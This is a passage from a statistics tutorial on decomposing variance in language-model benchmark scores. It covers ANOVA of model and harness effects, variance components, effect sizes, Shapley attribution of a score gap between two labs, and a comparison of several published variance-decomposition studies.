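$$y_{mhr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ the effect of the model, $\beta_h$ the effect of the harness, $\gamma_{mh}$ their interaction, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ the deviation of one run from the average of its pair. GPT-5.4's first run with the improved harness, for example, is

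$$59 = 58.11+0.89-0.11-0.39+0.50$$

GPT-5.4's mean is 0.89 above the overall mean, and the improved harness's mean is 0.11 below it. Adding both differences to the overall mean predicts a score of 58.89 for the pair. The pair averaged 58.5, so the interaction is −0.39. The first run scored half a point above the pair's average.

The sum of squares for a source of variation is its part of each score, squared and added up over all 18 scores. The harness effects are −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06, and each applies to six scores, so the harness's sum of squares is 6 × (24.45 + 0.01 + 25.56) = 300.1. The sums of squares add up to the total because every model ran equally often with every harness, which makes the cross terms cancel.

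| Source | Sum of squares | Variance share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.1 | 2.9% | 2 | 5.06 |
| Harness | 300.1 | 86.8% | 2 | 150.06 |
| Interaction | 32.6 | 9.4% | 4 | 8.14 |
| Repeat runs | 3.0 | 0.9% | 9 | 0.33 |
| Total | 345.8 | 100% | 17 | |

The degrees of freedom are the number of parts that can vary independently. The three harness effects must add up to zero, so any two determine the third, and harness has two degrees of freedom. Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives the mean square, which makes sources with different numbers of levels comparable. The mean square for repeat runs, 0.33, estimates the noise variance, so the standard deviation between runs is about 0.6 points.

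The usual test divides each mean square by the one for noise. If a source had no effect, this ratio would usually be near 1 and would exceed about 4 only one time in twenty. The ratios are 450 for the harness, 24 for the interaction and 15 for the model, so all three effects look real. Changing the population the claim is about, or the noise estimate, could change that conclusion.

### Fixed and random levels

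The test above treats the levels as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to these three models and three harnesses. To draw conclusions about models and harnesses in general, an experimenter has to treat the levels as random draws from larger populations.

With random levels, the differences between the models' means have an additional cause. Each mean depends partly on whether the model happened to suit the three harnesses in the experiment. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_{MH}^2$ are the variance components of the model, the harness and their interaction, the mean squares have these expected values:

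$$\text{model: }\ \sigma^2+2\sigma_{MH}^2+6\sigma_M^2$$

$$\text{harness: }\ \sigma^2+2\sigma_{MH}^2+6\sigma_H^2$$

$$\text{interaction: }\ \sigma^2+2\sigma_{MH}^2$$

The coefficient 2 is the number of runs for each model-harness pair, and the coefficient 6 is the number of runs for each model or harness. Setting the expected mean squares equal to the observed ones gives estimates of the variance components. The estimates are (150.06 − 8.14)/6 = 23.7 for the harness, (8.14 − 0.33)/2 = 3.9 for the interaction, and (5.06 − 8.14)/6 = −0.5 for the model.

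TIBCO's *Estimation of Variance Components* warns that estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative number, even though a variance can't be negative. Here, the negative estimate means that the models' means differ slightly less than we would expect from the interaction alone. The means are at most 1.8 points apart, a gap that could easily arise among three equally good models that suit different harnesses.

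When the levels are random, the test should therefore divide by the interaction's mean square instead of the noise. The harness ratio falls from 450 to 18, which still has a p-value of about 0.01. The model ratio falls from 15 to 0.6, which is no evidence of a difference. If the noise estimate is right, these three models still differ on average over these three harnesses, but the data don't show that they would differ on average over other harnesses.

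The negative estimate is also only weak evidence that models hardly differ. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores, and a sample of three gives little information about the wider population of models. Even if the true standard deviation between models were almost 4 points, three models would give a mean square this low about one time in twenty.

Software deals with negative estimates in different ways. SAS's *Negative Variance Component Estimates* explains that likelihood methods hold them at zero, while some older methods report them unchanged. Minitab's *Assessing sources of variation with variance components* lists, as one option, treating a negative estimate as evidence that the true value is zero. Replacing every negative estimate with zero makes the estimates too high on average. *Extending DerSimonian and Laird's methodology to perform network meta‐analyses* notes this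 bias in medical statistics. Zeros are common when a factor has few levels. *Hierarchical modelling of variance components makes analysis of resolvable incomplete block designs* finds them quite likely in crop trials with few blocks or replicates. A zero from a small benchmark experiment therefore often means that the experiment was too small to measure the component.

When one factor is fixed and the other random, statisticians disagree about which mean square to divide by. According to *BUGS in the Analysis of Biodiversity Experiments*, John Nelder called this the "great mixed-model muddle". Lab A and Lab B can avoid this problem because they want to explain a gap between two particular setups, so all their levels are fixed. It would also be hard to justify treating Zhang's harnesses as random, because nobody drew them from a population. The team built them as three steps of increasing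 sophistication, so they probably differ more than three harnesses chosen at random from similar products would.

### What the ratio of 7.8 measures

Zhang and colleagues summarise their grid with the ratio of harness variance to model variance, which is 7.8. To get the harness variance, they calculate the variance of each model's three scores, one per harness, and average it over the models, which gives 18.48. For the model variance, they calculate the variance of the models' scores under each harness and average it over the harnesses, which gives 2.37.

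MedicalHarness proves that both averages include the interaction. When the model is fixed, the score of a pair differs from that model's mean by $\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}$. The average square of this over all nine pairs is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_h\beta_h^2+\frac{1}{9}\sum_{m,h}\gamma_{mh}^2=16.67+1.81=18.48$$

The cross term is zero because each harness's interactions add up to zero over the models. When the harness is fixed instead, the score differs from the harness's mean by $\alpha_m+\gamma_{mh}$, and the same steps give 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37.

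The interaction makes up 10% of the harness variance and 76% of the model variance. Without it, the ratio of harness variance to model variance would be about 30 instead of 7.8. Counting it in both variances moves the ratio closer to 1, so the harness looks less dominant than it would from the main effects alone. Harness variance still exceeds model variance exactly when the harness has the larger main effect, but the size of the ratio depends on the interaction, including any noise in it.

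Zhang and colleagues use the label MV for two different quantities, which are easy to confuse. In their formula for dividing up the variance, MV is the variance of the models' means, which is 0.56 here, but in their results it refers to 2.37. Reporting the four variance shares separately avoids this ambiguity.

### Are the repeat runs too similar?

The tests so far rely on the noise estimate of 0.6 points, which looks too low. The median standard deviation in the coding-agent runs by Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 points on all 500 tasks. On 100 tasks, it would be $\sqrt5$ times as large, or about 3.4 points. Devstral-2 with the minimal harness, the configuration whose score (63.5%) is closest to those in the grid, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which would be about 2.5 points on 100 tasks.

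The next table shows the same test of the grid with 3.4 points as the noise. The third column gives the sum of squares that noise alone would produce on average, which is the noise variance (11.25) multiplied by the degrees of freedom.

| Source | Observed sum of squares | Expected from noise alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.1 | 22.5 | 0.64 |
| Harness | 300.1 | 22.5 | 0.000002 |
| Interaction | 32.6 | 45.0 | 0.58 |

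The harness effect is clearly larger than the noise. The other two effects are smaller than noise alone would typically produce. Even with the lower noise figure of 2.5 points, the interaction has a p-value of 0.25. It would stand out clearly only if the true noise were below about 1.9 points.

This also weakens the evidence that changing the harness changes the ranking of the models. Zhang and colleagues counted six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, each of two models under two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point. If the models were equally good under every harness, noise alone would produce six reversals 47% of the time, even though six is the most possible with three models and three harnesses. Each pair of models can reverse in at most two of its three comparisons.

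The larger noise figure may not apply. Bjarnason and colleagues tested different models with different harnesses, and the newer models may behave more consistently. The scaling also depends on the 100 tasks having the same share of unpredictable ones as the 500.

The agreement between the repeats is nevertheless surprising. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.6 points means that the result typically changes between two runs on fewer than one task in 100. Devstral-2's figure implies about 12 in 100. Over five attempts at each task, it both passed and failed about 27% of tasks. With noise of 2.5 points, nine pairs of runs would agree as closely as Zhang's about three times in 100,000. Cached responses or choosing the final runs from a larger number could explain this, although there is no direct evidence of either. Counting the tasks whose results changed between the two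 runs would show whether the agents were this consistent.

None of these tests accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one raised the average score by 10 points. If this change gained 15 tasks and lost 5, the standard error of the increase for new tasks of the same kind would be about 4.4 points, however many repeats were run. Even the harness effect would then be only a little more than twice its standard error.

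### Eta-squared and omega-squared

The variance share in the analysis-of-variance table is also called eta-squared ($\eta^2$). It tends to be too high, because noise adds to every sum of squares. Omega-squared subtracts the expected contribution of the noise:

$$\omega^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}-df_{\text{effect}}\,MS_{\text{noise}}}{SS_{\text{total}}+MS_{\text{noise}}}$$

With the noise estimate from the grid, the interaction's share falls only slightly, from 9.4% to 9.0%. With noise of 3.4 points, the numerator is negative (32.6 − 45.0), so the best estimate of the share is zero.

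Zhang and colleagues recommend partial eta-squared for the interaction. It divides the interaction's sum of squares by the combined sum of squares for the interaction and noise, leaving out the main effects. In their grid it is 32.6/(32.6 + 3.0), or 0.92, but the interaction accounts for only 9.4% of the total variation, so a reader who mistook partial eta-squared for the share of total variation would overestimate the interaction about tenfold.

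Partial eta-squared is also badly biased upward in small experiments. With 4 degrees of freedom for the interaction and 9 for noise, it would average 4/13, or 0.31, even if there were no interaction. Zhang and colleagues mention this bias and advise reporting omega-squared or an interval alongside partial eta-squared.

### From effects to the gap between two laboratories

Lab A and Lab B want to explain 7 points, and a variance share doesn't directly do that. To see how effects relate to the gap, let $x_i$ be the −1 or +1 that stands for the level of setting $i$ in the design table. Any set of 32 scores then has the form

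$$y=b_0+\sum_i b_ix_i+\sum_{i<j}b_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_{i<j<k}b_{ijk}x_ix_jx_k+\cdots$$

Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect. Products of two or four settings are +1 in both laboratories' configurations, so those interactions cancel in the gap, along with $b_0$. The other products go from −1 to +1, so their coefficients count twice:

$$y_{\text{Lab B}}-y_{\text{Lab A}}=2\Big(\sum_i b_i+\sum_{i<j<k}b_{ijk}+b_{ABCDE}\Big)$$

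In the example, the three main-effect coefficients add up to −3.5, so the gap is 2 × (−3.5) = −7 points.

Variance shares follow a different rule, because they use squared effects. In a balanced two-level design with $N$ scores, an effect's sum of squares is $N$ times its squared coefficient. The 16 noise-free scores of the mirrored design give these figures:

| Source | Effect (points) | Share of the gap | Sum of squares | Variance share |
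|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −4 | 57% | 64 | 64% |
| Template | −2 | 29% | 16 | 16% |
| Temperature | −1 | 14% | 4 | 4% |
| Extraction × template | −2 | 0% | 16 | 16% |

Temperature accounts for a seventh of the gap but only 4% of the variance, while the interaction accounts for 16% of the variance and none of the gap. Squaring the effects to compute variance shares also removes their signs, so two settings with effects of +5 and −5 would both have large shares even though their contributions to the gap cancel. To explain the gap, the laboratories should report signed effects in points.

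### Shapley values

Another way to divide the gap is to switch the settings from Lab A's to Lab B's one at a time and record how much the score changes at each step. The change from each setting depends on the order. If extraction comes first, it lowers the score by 2 points and the template then lowers it by 4. If the template comes first, it has no effect and extraction then lowers the score by 6. A setting's Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition, is its average change over all orders. Here it is −4 for extraction and −2 for the template, the same as the main effects.

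A setting's main effect equals its average effect over all switching orders if there are no interactions among three or more settings. Switching setting $i$ changes the term $b_{ij}x_ix_j$ by $-2b_{ij}$ if $j$ is still at Lab A's level and by $+2b_{ij}$ if $j$ has already switched. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the interaction averages to zero, leaving the main effect, $2b_i$.

A three-factor interaction makes a difference. Its term changes by $+2b_{ijk}$ when $i$ is the first or last of the three settings to switch, and by $-2b_{ijk}$ when it is in the middle. Each position occurs in a third of the orders, so the average is $\tfrac{2}{3}b_{ijk}$. In general,

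$$\text{Shapley value of } i = 2\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\text{ odd}}\frac{b_S}{|S|}$$

where the sum covers every set $S$ that contains $i$ and has an odd number of settings. Each odd interaction is split equally among its settings, so Shapley values always add up to the gap exactly, whereas main effects may not. A three-factor interaction of 2.4 points, the size found in Liu's agent data, would shift the Shapley values of its three components by 0.8 points each.

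Splitting a three-way interaction equally among its settings is a convention, because the experiment can't show that one setting contributes more than the others to an effect that requires all three. Shapley values also require an estimate of every interaction that involves an odd number of settings, which generally means running all 32 configurations. Lab A and Lab B need the remaining runs only if the sum of the main effects differs from the measured gap by more than the noise.

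### Models for answers that are right or wrong

Analysis of variance treats a score as a number that can move up or down freely, but an answer to one item is either right or wrong, and a score can't go above 100%. The mismatch matters little when scores are between about 30% and 70%, but it matters a lot near 0% or 100%.

Logistic models deal with this by working with odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds or logit, can take any value. The model assumes that switching a setting adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The same factor changes a probability less near the top of the scale than in the middle. A factor of 1.5 raises 50% to 60%, but 90% only to 93.1% and 98% only to 98.7%.

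Whether an interaction exists can therefore depend on the scale. Suppose a configuration scores 95%, and each of two settings divides the odds by 4. Either setting alone lowers the score to 82.6%, a loss of about 12 points, but both together lower it to 54.3%, a loss of about 41. This is a large interaction on the percentage scale, but there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. Other interactions exist on every scale. In the example, the template has no effect with the lenient extraction rule but lowers the score with the strict one, and no change of scale can make those two effects equal.

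Items also differ in difficulty. A mixed logistic model includes this:

$$\log\frac{p_{ic}}{1-p_{ic}}=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_kx_{kc}+u_i$$

Here $p_{ic}$ is the probability of a correct answer to item $i$ in configuration $c$, $x_{kc}$ is the level of setting $k$, and $u_i$ is how easy item $i$ is. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects for the settings with random effects for the items, which it treats as draws from a normal distribution. Interactions between settings can be added as before.

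The item term changes what the coefficients mean. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on half the items and a 10% chance on the others, for an average of 50%. Tripling the odds on every item raises the two probabilities to 96.4% and 25%, so the average rises to 60.7%. Tripling the odds of a single probability of 50% would raise it to 75%. Converting a coefficient from the mixed model directly into points would therefore overestimate the effect. The better method is to predict the probability for every item in every configuration, average over the items, and calculate the effects from those averages. The effects are then in points, and with all 32 configurations they add up to the gap as before, apart from interactions among an odd number of factors.

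Keller and colleagues fitted statistical models of this family to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that the statistical models estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also estimate each question's difficulty, which can reveal faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models.

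The formula above assumes that a setting has the same effect on the log-odds of every item. A strict extraction rule probably violates this assumption, because it matters mainly for items whose answers come in an unusual form. To make claims about new items, the laboratories should add a second random term that lets each setting's effect vary between items. Otherwise the standard errors will usually be too small. The laboratories should also add a random term for each run, to account for anything that raises or lowers scores across the whole run.

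A logistic model can fail to give a finite estimate of an effect when results are extreme. If Lab B's token limit cut off every answer and the score was 0%, the estimated effect on the log-odds would be minus infinity. The effect in points would still be well defined, which is another reason to report it.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and updates it with the results. The prior keeps estimates finite when a score is 0% or 100% and prevents a variance component from being negative. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of such models and software for evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, intended particularly for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results in a group.

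The models are hierarchical, meaning that they treat related quantities as draws from a common distribution and estimate that distribution too. Suppose one of twelve templates scores 4 points above the average with a standard error of 2 points, and the true standard deviation between templates is also 2 points. The best estimate of that template's effect is $2^2/(2^2+2^2)$, or half, of the 4 points, which is 2 points. This adjustment, called partial pooling, is needed because the highest of twelve scores is probably high partly by luck. It helps Lab A and Lab B less because their factors have only two levels each.

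Agents cause an additional problem because they tend to solve a given task either every time or never. Luettgau and colleagues found this on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts at each task by each model. An ordinary binomial model fitted the results poorly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary around its predicted value, fitted better. In that model, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels and o1 on easy and medium tasks, but it did not clearly help o1 on hard ones.

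Luettgau and colleagues also compared the beta-binomial model with a binomial model that left out reasoning effort, and took the beta-binomial model's better fit as evidence that effort matters. But the models also differed in their distributions, so the better fit could have come from that difference instead. The estimated effects of reasoning effort are better evidence of whether it matters.

The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, which is also when these models are most attractive. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The prior gave a 95% probability that the standard deviation between the two domains was below 0.2. It had little effect because there were more than 8,000 answers, but with 20 answers in each domain it would have removed most of the difference between the two estimates. Luettgau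 and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior first to check that they look reasonable. An experimenter should also repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

Their rule for comparing two estimates also needs caution. They call a result inconclusive if the 95% intervals partly overlap, and call two models equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. But two scores 3 points apart, each with an independent standard error of 1 point, have overlapping intervals even though their difference is more than twice its standard error of 1.4. And a very wide interval can contain a narrow one because there are few data. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is safer. To call two settings equivalent, the laboratories should first decide how small a difference they would ignore, say 1 point, and check that the whole interval lies within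 it.

### Testing the analysis on known answers

With so many choices of model and error term, it helps to test the whole analysis on a case where the answer is known. Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, did this for their own software, which runs factorial experiments on systems made of several AI components. Their test system answered questions from HotpotQA, the benchmark in Liu's agent experiment. It had three factors:

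| Factor | Levels | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | none, search, search with re-ranking | large effect |
| Model | three sizes | larger models do better |
| "Finalize" step | on, off | no effect |

The experiment was deliberately set up to have a retrieval effect. Searching usually found the paragraphs containing the answer, so a system without search had to do worse. The "finalize" step was a dummy factor, because both of its levels returned the answer unchanged. Each of the 18 configurations answered 50 questions, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 2.

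The analysis recovered both known results. The average grade was 0.75 without retrieval, 1.48 with search and 1.71 with re-ranking. The averages for the two levels of the dummy factor were 1.32 and 1.30 (p = 0.68). Retrieval also interacted with model size, raising the smallest model's grade by 1.23 but the largest model's by only 0.65. The largest model had less room to improve, but the interaction also appeared in a statistical model based on log-odds, so the limit of the grading scale is probably not the whole explanation.

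The dummy factor also gives a rough idea of the noise without extra runs, a use that Lukassen and colleagues don't discuss. They ran each configuration only once, but two configurations that differ only in the dummy are repeat runs. Across the nine such pairs, the average grades differed by at most 0.08.

However, a single dummy factor is a weak test. If an analysis reported standard errors half as large as they should be, the dummy would reveal the fault, by showing a clear effect where none exists, only about a third of the time. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added a permutation test. They randomly reassigned the 900 grades to different answers, which destroyed any real link between factors and grades, and repeated the analysis. Across 500 reshuffles, the analysis flagged factors as significant 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

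Reshuffling individual answers is valid only if the answers are independent. Lab A and Lab B change the GPU only between sessions, so they should reshuffle whole sessions to test the hardware effect. With eight sessions, four on each GPU type, there are 70 ways to assign the GPU labels, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 3%. With four sessions, two on each type, there are only six ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 33%, which is too high for the test ever to give a clear result.

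Even a well-calibrated analysis can run into problems with a particular dataset. In the HotpotQA experiment, the software could not estimate how much the questions varied in difficulty, so it switched to a simpler analysis without that term and warned that the p-values were unstable. Lukassen and colleagues also checked the ranking of configurations by repeatedly splitting the questions into random halves. The rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.91 and differed mainly in the top few configurations, which had almost the same grades.

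The laboratories can check their analysis by planting a known effect in their own data, without running the model again. They could attach a meaningless label to half of their runs, balanced against the real settings, and change six correct answers to wrong in every labelled run. With 300 items, this lowers the score of each labelled run by exactly 2 points, so the estimated effect of the label should fall by the same amount. If it doesn't, the design table or the code probably contains a mistake.

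## What published variance decompositions found and why they disagree

Several published studies have divided the variation in benchmark scores among models, settings and chance, and their results differ widely. In one study, about a quarter of the variation comes from the harness and from how well it suits particular models. In another, settings account for more of the variation than models do on three of four benchmarks. In a third study, changes in the prompt account for up to about half of the variation. Much of the disagreement arises because each study reports percentages of a different total.

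### Do models or settings matter more?

Li and colleagues and *MedicalHarness* both crossed models with settings in a full grid, and they reached opposite answers.

The grid by Li and colleagues has 612 scores, each for one model on one benchmark in one configuration. Their variance analysis used only the configurations in which the model writes its answer, which gives 3 models × 4 templates × 3 sampling settings × 3 numbers of worked examples, or 108 scores per benchmark. The main effects of the settings accounted for 34.7% of the variation on BBQ, 26.6% on ToxiGen (a test of recognising implicit hate speech) and 22.2% on XSTest, while the models accounted for 9.1%, 1.8% and 9.3% respectively. TruthfulQA was the exception, as the models accounted for more of the variation (25.4%) than the settings did (18.7%).

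The figure for settings is the sum of three factors, so it doesn't mean any one setting matters more than the choice of model. On XSTest, the three settings average 7.4% each, less than the models' share.

Interactions, both between two settings and between a model and a setting, were larger than either, at 41% to 54%. The grid has no repeats within cells, so the remaining 11% to 23% mixes higher-order interactions with noise. Even if the remainder were all noise, we would expect noise to add only 4 to 8 percentage points to the interaction share, so most of the interaction is probably real.

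The exact sizes are less certain. Two common ways of computing sums of squares, Type II and Type III, should agree when every combination has the same number of scores, as it does here. But the settings' share on ToxiGen is 26.6% with one and 7.7% with the other, and Li and colleagues don't explain the gap. With either method, settings account for a larger share than models on the same three benchmarks.

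Some apparent sensitivity to settings can also come from bugs in the harness. An earlier version of the harness cut off the end of long prompts, including the question. After Li and colleagues fixed this and seven other bugs, individual scores changed by as much as 51 points.

### How often two models swap places

A variance share doesn't tell a reader whether the better model would still come out ahead. Li and colleagues therefore also counted, for each pair of models, the configurations in which each one leads. If model A leads in $N_A$ of the $N$ configurations and model B in $N_B$, their measure is

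$$\frac{\min(N_A,N_B)}{N}$$

The share of configurations giving the minority verdict is 0 if one model never beats the other, and it can't exceed 50%. For the pair of models whose ranking changed most often, the minority verdict appeared in 23 of 48 configurations on TruthfulQA, 21 on BBQ, 17 on ToxiGen and 14 on XSTest. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes that allows only likelihood scoring, it appeared in 3 of 12.

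On TruthfulQA, two evaluators who picked configurations at random would therefore disagree roughly half the time about which of these two models leads. Part of this disagreement comes from mixing two scoring methods. With written answers alone, the highest rate on TruthfulQA falls from 48% to 36%, and with likelihood scoring alone, no pair of models changes order. The measure also counts a lead of one item the same as a lead of 20 points, so a high rate may only mean that two models are nearly equal.

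### Five models in five harnesses

*MedicalHarness* ran five open models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five agent harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. Each model-harness pair attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts. The tasks fall into four groups: clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and using hospital websites. Averaged over the groups, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and repeat runs for 18%.

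The model accounted for more of the variation than the harness in every group. The harness and its interaction together accounted for 40% on the patient histories and 15% on the calculations. On the data-processing tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repeat runs accounted for 40% of the variation, slightly more than the model did.

The "about a quarter" for harness and interaction is also somewhat too high, because noise adds to both. The omega-squared correction from the previous section corrects for this. With 75 scores per group, repeat runs have 50 degrees of freedom and the harness and interaction together have 20, so noise should contribute about 20/50 of the repeat-run share to them. Subtracting this from the published shares lowers the average from 24% to 17%. For data processing, the interaction share falls from 14.1% to about 1.4%, since noise alone would give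 12.7%.

No harness was best for every model. The leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task group, both involving Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B. Many of the differences came from whether the agent delivered an answer. On calculations and patient histories, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, a given model's scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

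### Variation in single answers

Two other studies analysed individual answers instead of average scores, which gives the percentages a different meaning.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small changes to benchmark questions that should leave the right answer the same. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or emotional phrases, and had a language model paraphrase the text. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and analysed each model separately. If $p_i$ is the share of prompt versions in which the model answers item $i$ correctly, the variance of its right-or-wrong answers splits into two parts:

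$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

This split is the one used earlier for items and repeat runs, with prompt versions replacing the repeats. The prompt part therefore comes from items that the model answers correctly under some prompt versions and incorrectly under others.

The prompt accounted for about half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Its share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt version only once, so their estimate of the prompt's effect includes answer changes that would have occurred if the same prompt had been run again. They acknowledge that this makes their estimate an upper bound.

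Scores need not change much between prompt wordings even when the prompt part is half of the variance. Suppose a model answers 300 items under five wordings, and each item is wrong under exactly one wording, with 60 items wrong under each. The score is 80% under every wording, but the prompt part is 100% of the variance because every item is equally hard on average and all the variation occurs within items.

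Word-level changes such as typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points, averaged over six benchmarks. Paraphrases lowered it by 0 to 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7. Padding the prompt with extra characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. Each figure compares the original prompt with the worst version in its group, so the drops are somewhat larger than a typical change would cause.

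Potatmitis and colleagues tested ten reasoning strategies on one model and, separately, twelve models with one prompting method. They ran each strategy and model 30 times on six benchmarks. They attributed variation to sources in a fixed order: benchmark, system (a strategy or a model), benchmark–system interaction, items, system–item interactions, repeat runs and number of tokens used. Repeat runs accounted for 1.2% of the variation in the strategy experiment and 0.6% in the model experiment. About a quarter of the variation remained unexplained in both.

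"Repeat" covers only shifts that raise or lower the score of a whole run, so its small share of the variance doesn't show that run-to-run variation hardly matters. If a model answers an item correctly in 15 of 30 runs, and different items go wrong in different runs, nearly all of that variation ends up in the unexplained quarter of the variance. Ordinary randomness in the answers is therefore probably a large part of what Potatmitis and colleagues couldn't explain.

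Their head-to-head comparisons fit this reading. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of pairs of runs, and the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88%. Someone who ran the two strategies once each would have a substantial chance of ranking them in the wrong order.

### Scores that nobody assigned to conditions

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, decomposed the variance in existing scores instead of running an experiment. They analysed more than 4,000 models submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, each scored on six benchmarks. The factors were the benchmark and the model's architecture, contributor and deployment type, such as a chat model or a merger of several models.

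The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variation, mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor accounted for 9%, the architecture for 4% and the deployment type for 2%. Interactions accounted for 27%, and the remaining 15% combined the four-way interaction with unexplained variation. The analysis included no harness or sampling factor, so it can't show whether those settings matter.

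Contributors chose their own architectures and tuning methods. One with plenty of computing power may choose a strong base model and also tune it well, and the contributor's share of the variance then includes the benefits of both. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading that share as the causal effect of a person or team, since it also reflects unrecorded differences in training and documentation. Many submissions are variants of the same few base models, and many combinations of factors never occur. When Hardy and colleagues added model size to the analysis, the architecture's share rose from 4.2% to 6.3%, while the share for its three-way interaction with contributor and deployment type fell from 8.0% to 4.7%.

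A leaderboard rarely contains two submissions that differ in only one factor, so variance shares computed from it show which kinds of submission scored differently but only suggest why.

### The results in one table

| Study | What varied | Data | Repeat runs | Shares of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 models, 3 settings | Average scores | None within cells | Models 2–25%, settings 19–35%, interactions 41–54%, remainder 11–23% |
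| *MedicalHarness* | 5 models, 5 harnesses | Scores of single runs | 3 | Models 58%, harnesses 12%, interaction 12%, repeat runs 18% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Items and prompt versions, one model at a time | Single answers | None | Prompts about 50% for most open models and over 25% for commercial ones, items the rest |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | 10 strategies or 12 models, with benchmarks and items | Single answers | 30 | Systems, benchmarks, items and their interactions 68–72%, token use 1–6%, repeat runs 0.6–1.2%, remainder 25–27% |
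| Hardy and colleagues | Benchmarks, contributors, architectures, deployment types | Leaderboard scores | None | Benchmarks 43%, contributors 9%, architectures 4%, deployment 2%, interactions 27%, remainder 15% |

### Why the choice of models changes the harness's share

A share is a fraction, and everything else in the experiment goes into its denominator. The grid by Zhang and colleagues gave an estimated harness variance of 23.7, in squared percentage points. Leave aside interactions and noise, and suppose the models in another experiment have a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 points. The harness's share is then

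$$\frac{23.7}{23.7+100}=19\%$$

If the models differ by a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same harnesses account for 23.7/24.7, or 96%, of the variance, even though their effect in points is the same in both cases.

The range of models compared explains much of the disagreement about whether models or settings matter more. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal leaderboard scores and found that the harness dominated. Li and colleagues compared three models of similar size. *MedicalHarness* used a wider range of models and found that the model dominated.

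The patient-history tasks in *MedicalHarness* show the same thing within one study. With all five models, the ratio of harness variance to model variance is 0.64. With only the three models in the main results table, it is 1.45. The published averages for each pair also let us recalculate the shares without run-to-run variation:

| | Five models | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models (squared points) | 119 | 73 |
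| Variance between harnesses (squared points) | 64 | 116 |
| Harness's share | 29% | 54% |

The weakest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, averaged 46% on these tasks, while the other three averaged between 61% and 80%. Leaving it out makes the differences between models smaller. It also makes the differences between harnesses larger on average, so both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio change.

Ratios become especially unstable when the models barely differ. On ToxiGen, the models accounted for only 1.8% of the variance, and the settings' share was 14.9 times as large. Li and colleagues resampled the configurations, and the largest ratio across the four benchmarks in each resample ranged from 3.2 to 249.

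### The levels of the settings matter too

One unusual level can supply most of a setting's variance. If four templates give scores of 70, 70, 70 and 50, the variance is 75, but without the last template it is 0. In the grid by Li and colleagues, the step-by-step template caused many extraction failures on XSTest. When they kept only the cells where extraction worked at least 95% of the time, the ratio of settings variance to model variance fell from 2.4 to 1.7 on XSTest and hardly changed on the other three benchmarks.

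A setting's effect also depends on the conditions in which it is tested. *MedicalHarness* includes experiments with a purpose-built harness that can switch off individual mechanisms, such as summarising the older part of a long conversation. With input limited to 65,536 tokens, switching off the summaries lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the website tasks by 39 points. In the main experiment, the models had much longer context windows and the harnesses summarised in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so summarising could have changed the average score by at most 5 points.

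### Items, averages and repeats

Whether an analysis uses single answers or average scores can change a share by a factor of more than a hundred. Lab A scored 70% and Lab B scored 63% on the same 300 items. If the data consist of those two scores, the difference between the setups accounts for all of the variation. If they consist of the 600 right-or-wrong answers, the overall average is 66.5%, and the share is

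$$\frac{0.035^2}{0.665\times0.335}\approx0.5\%$$

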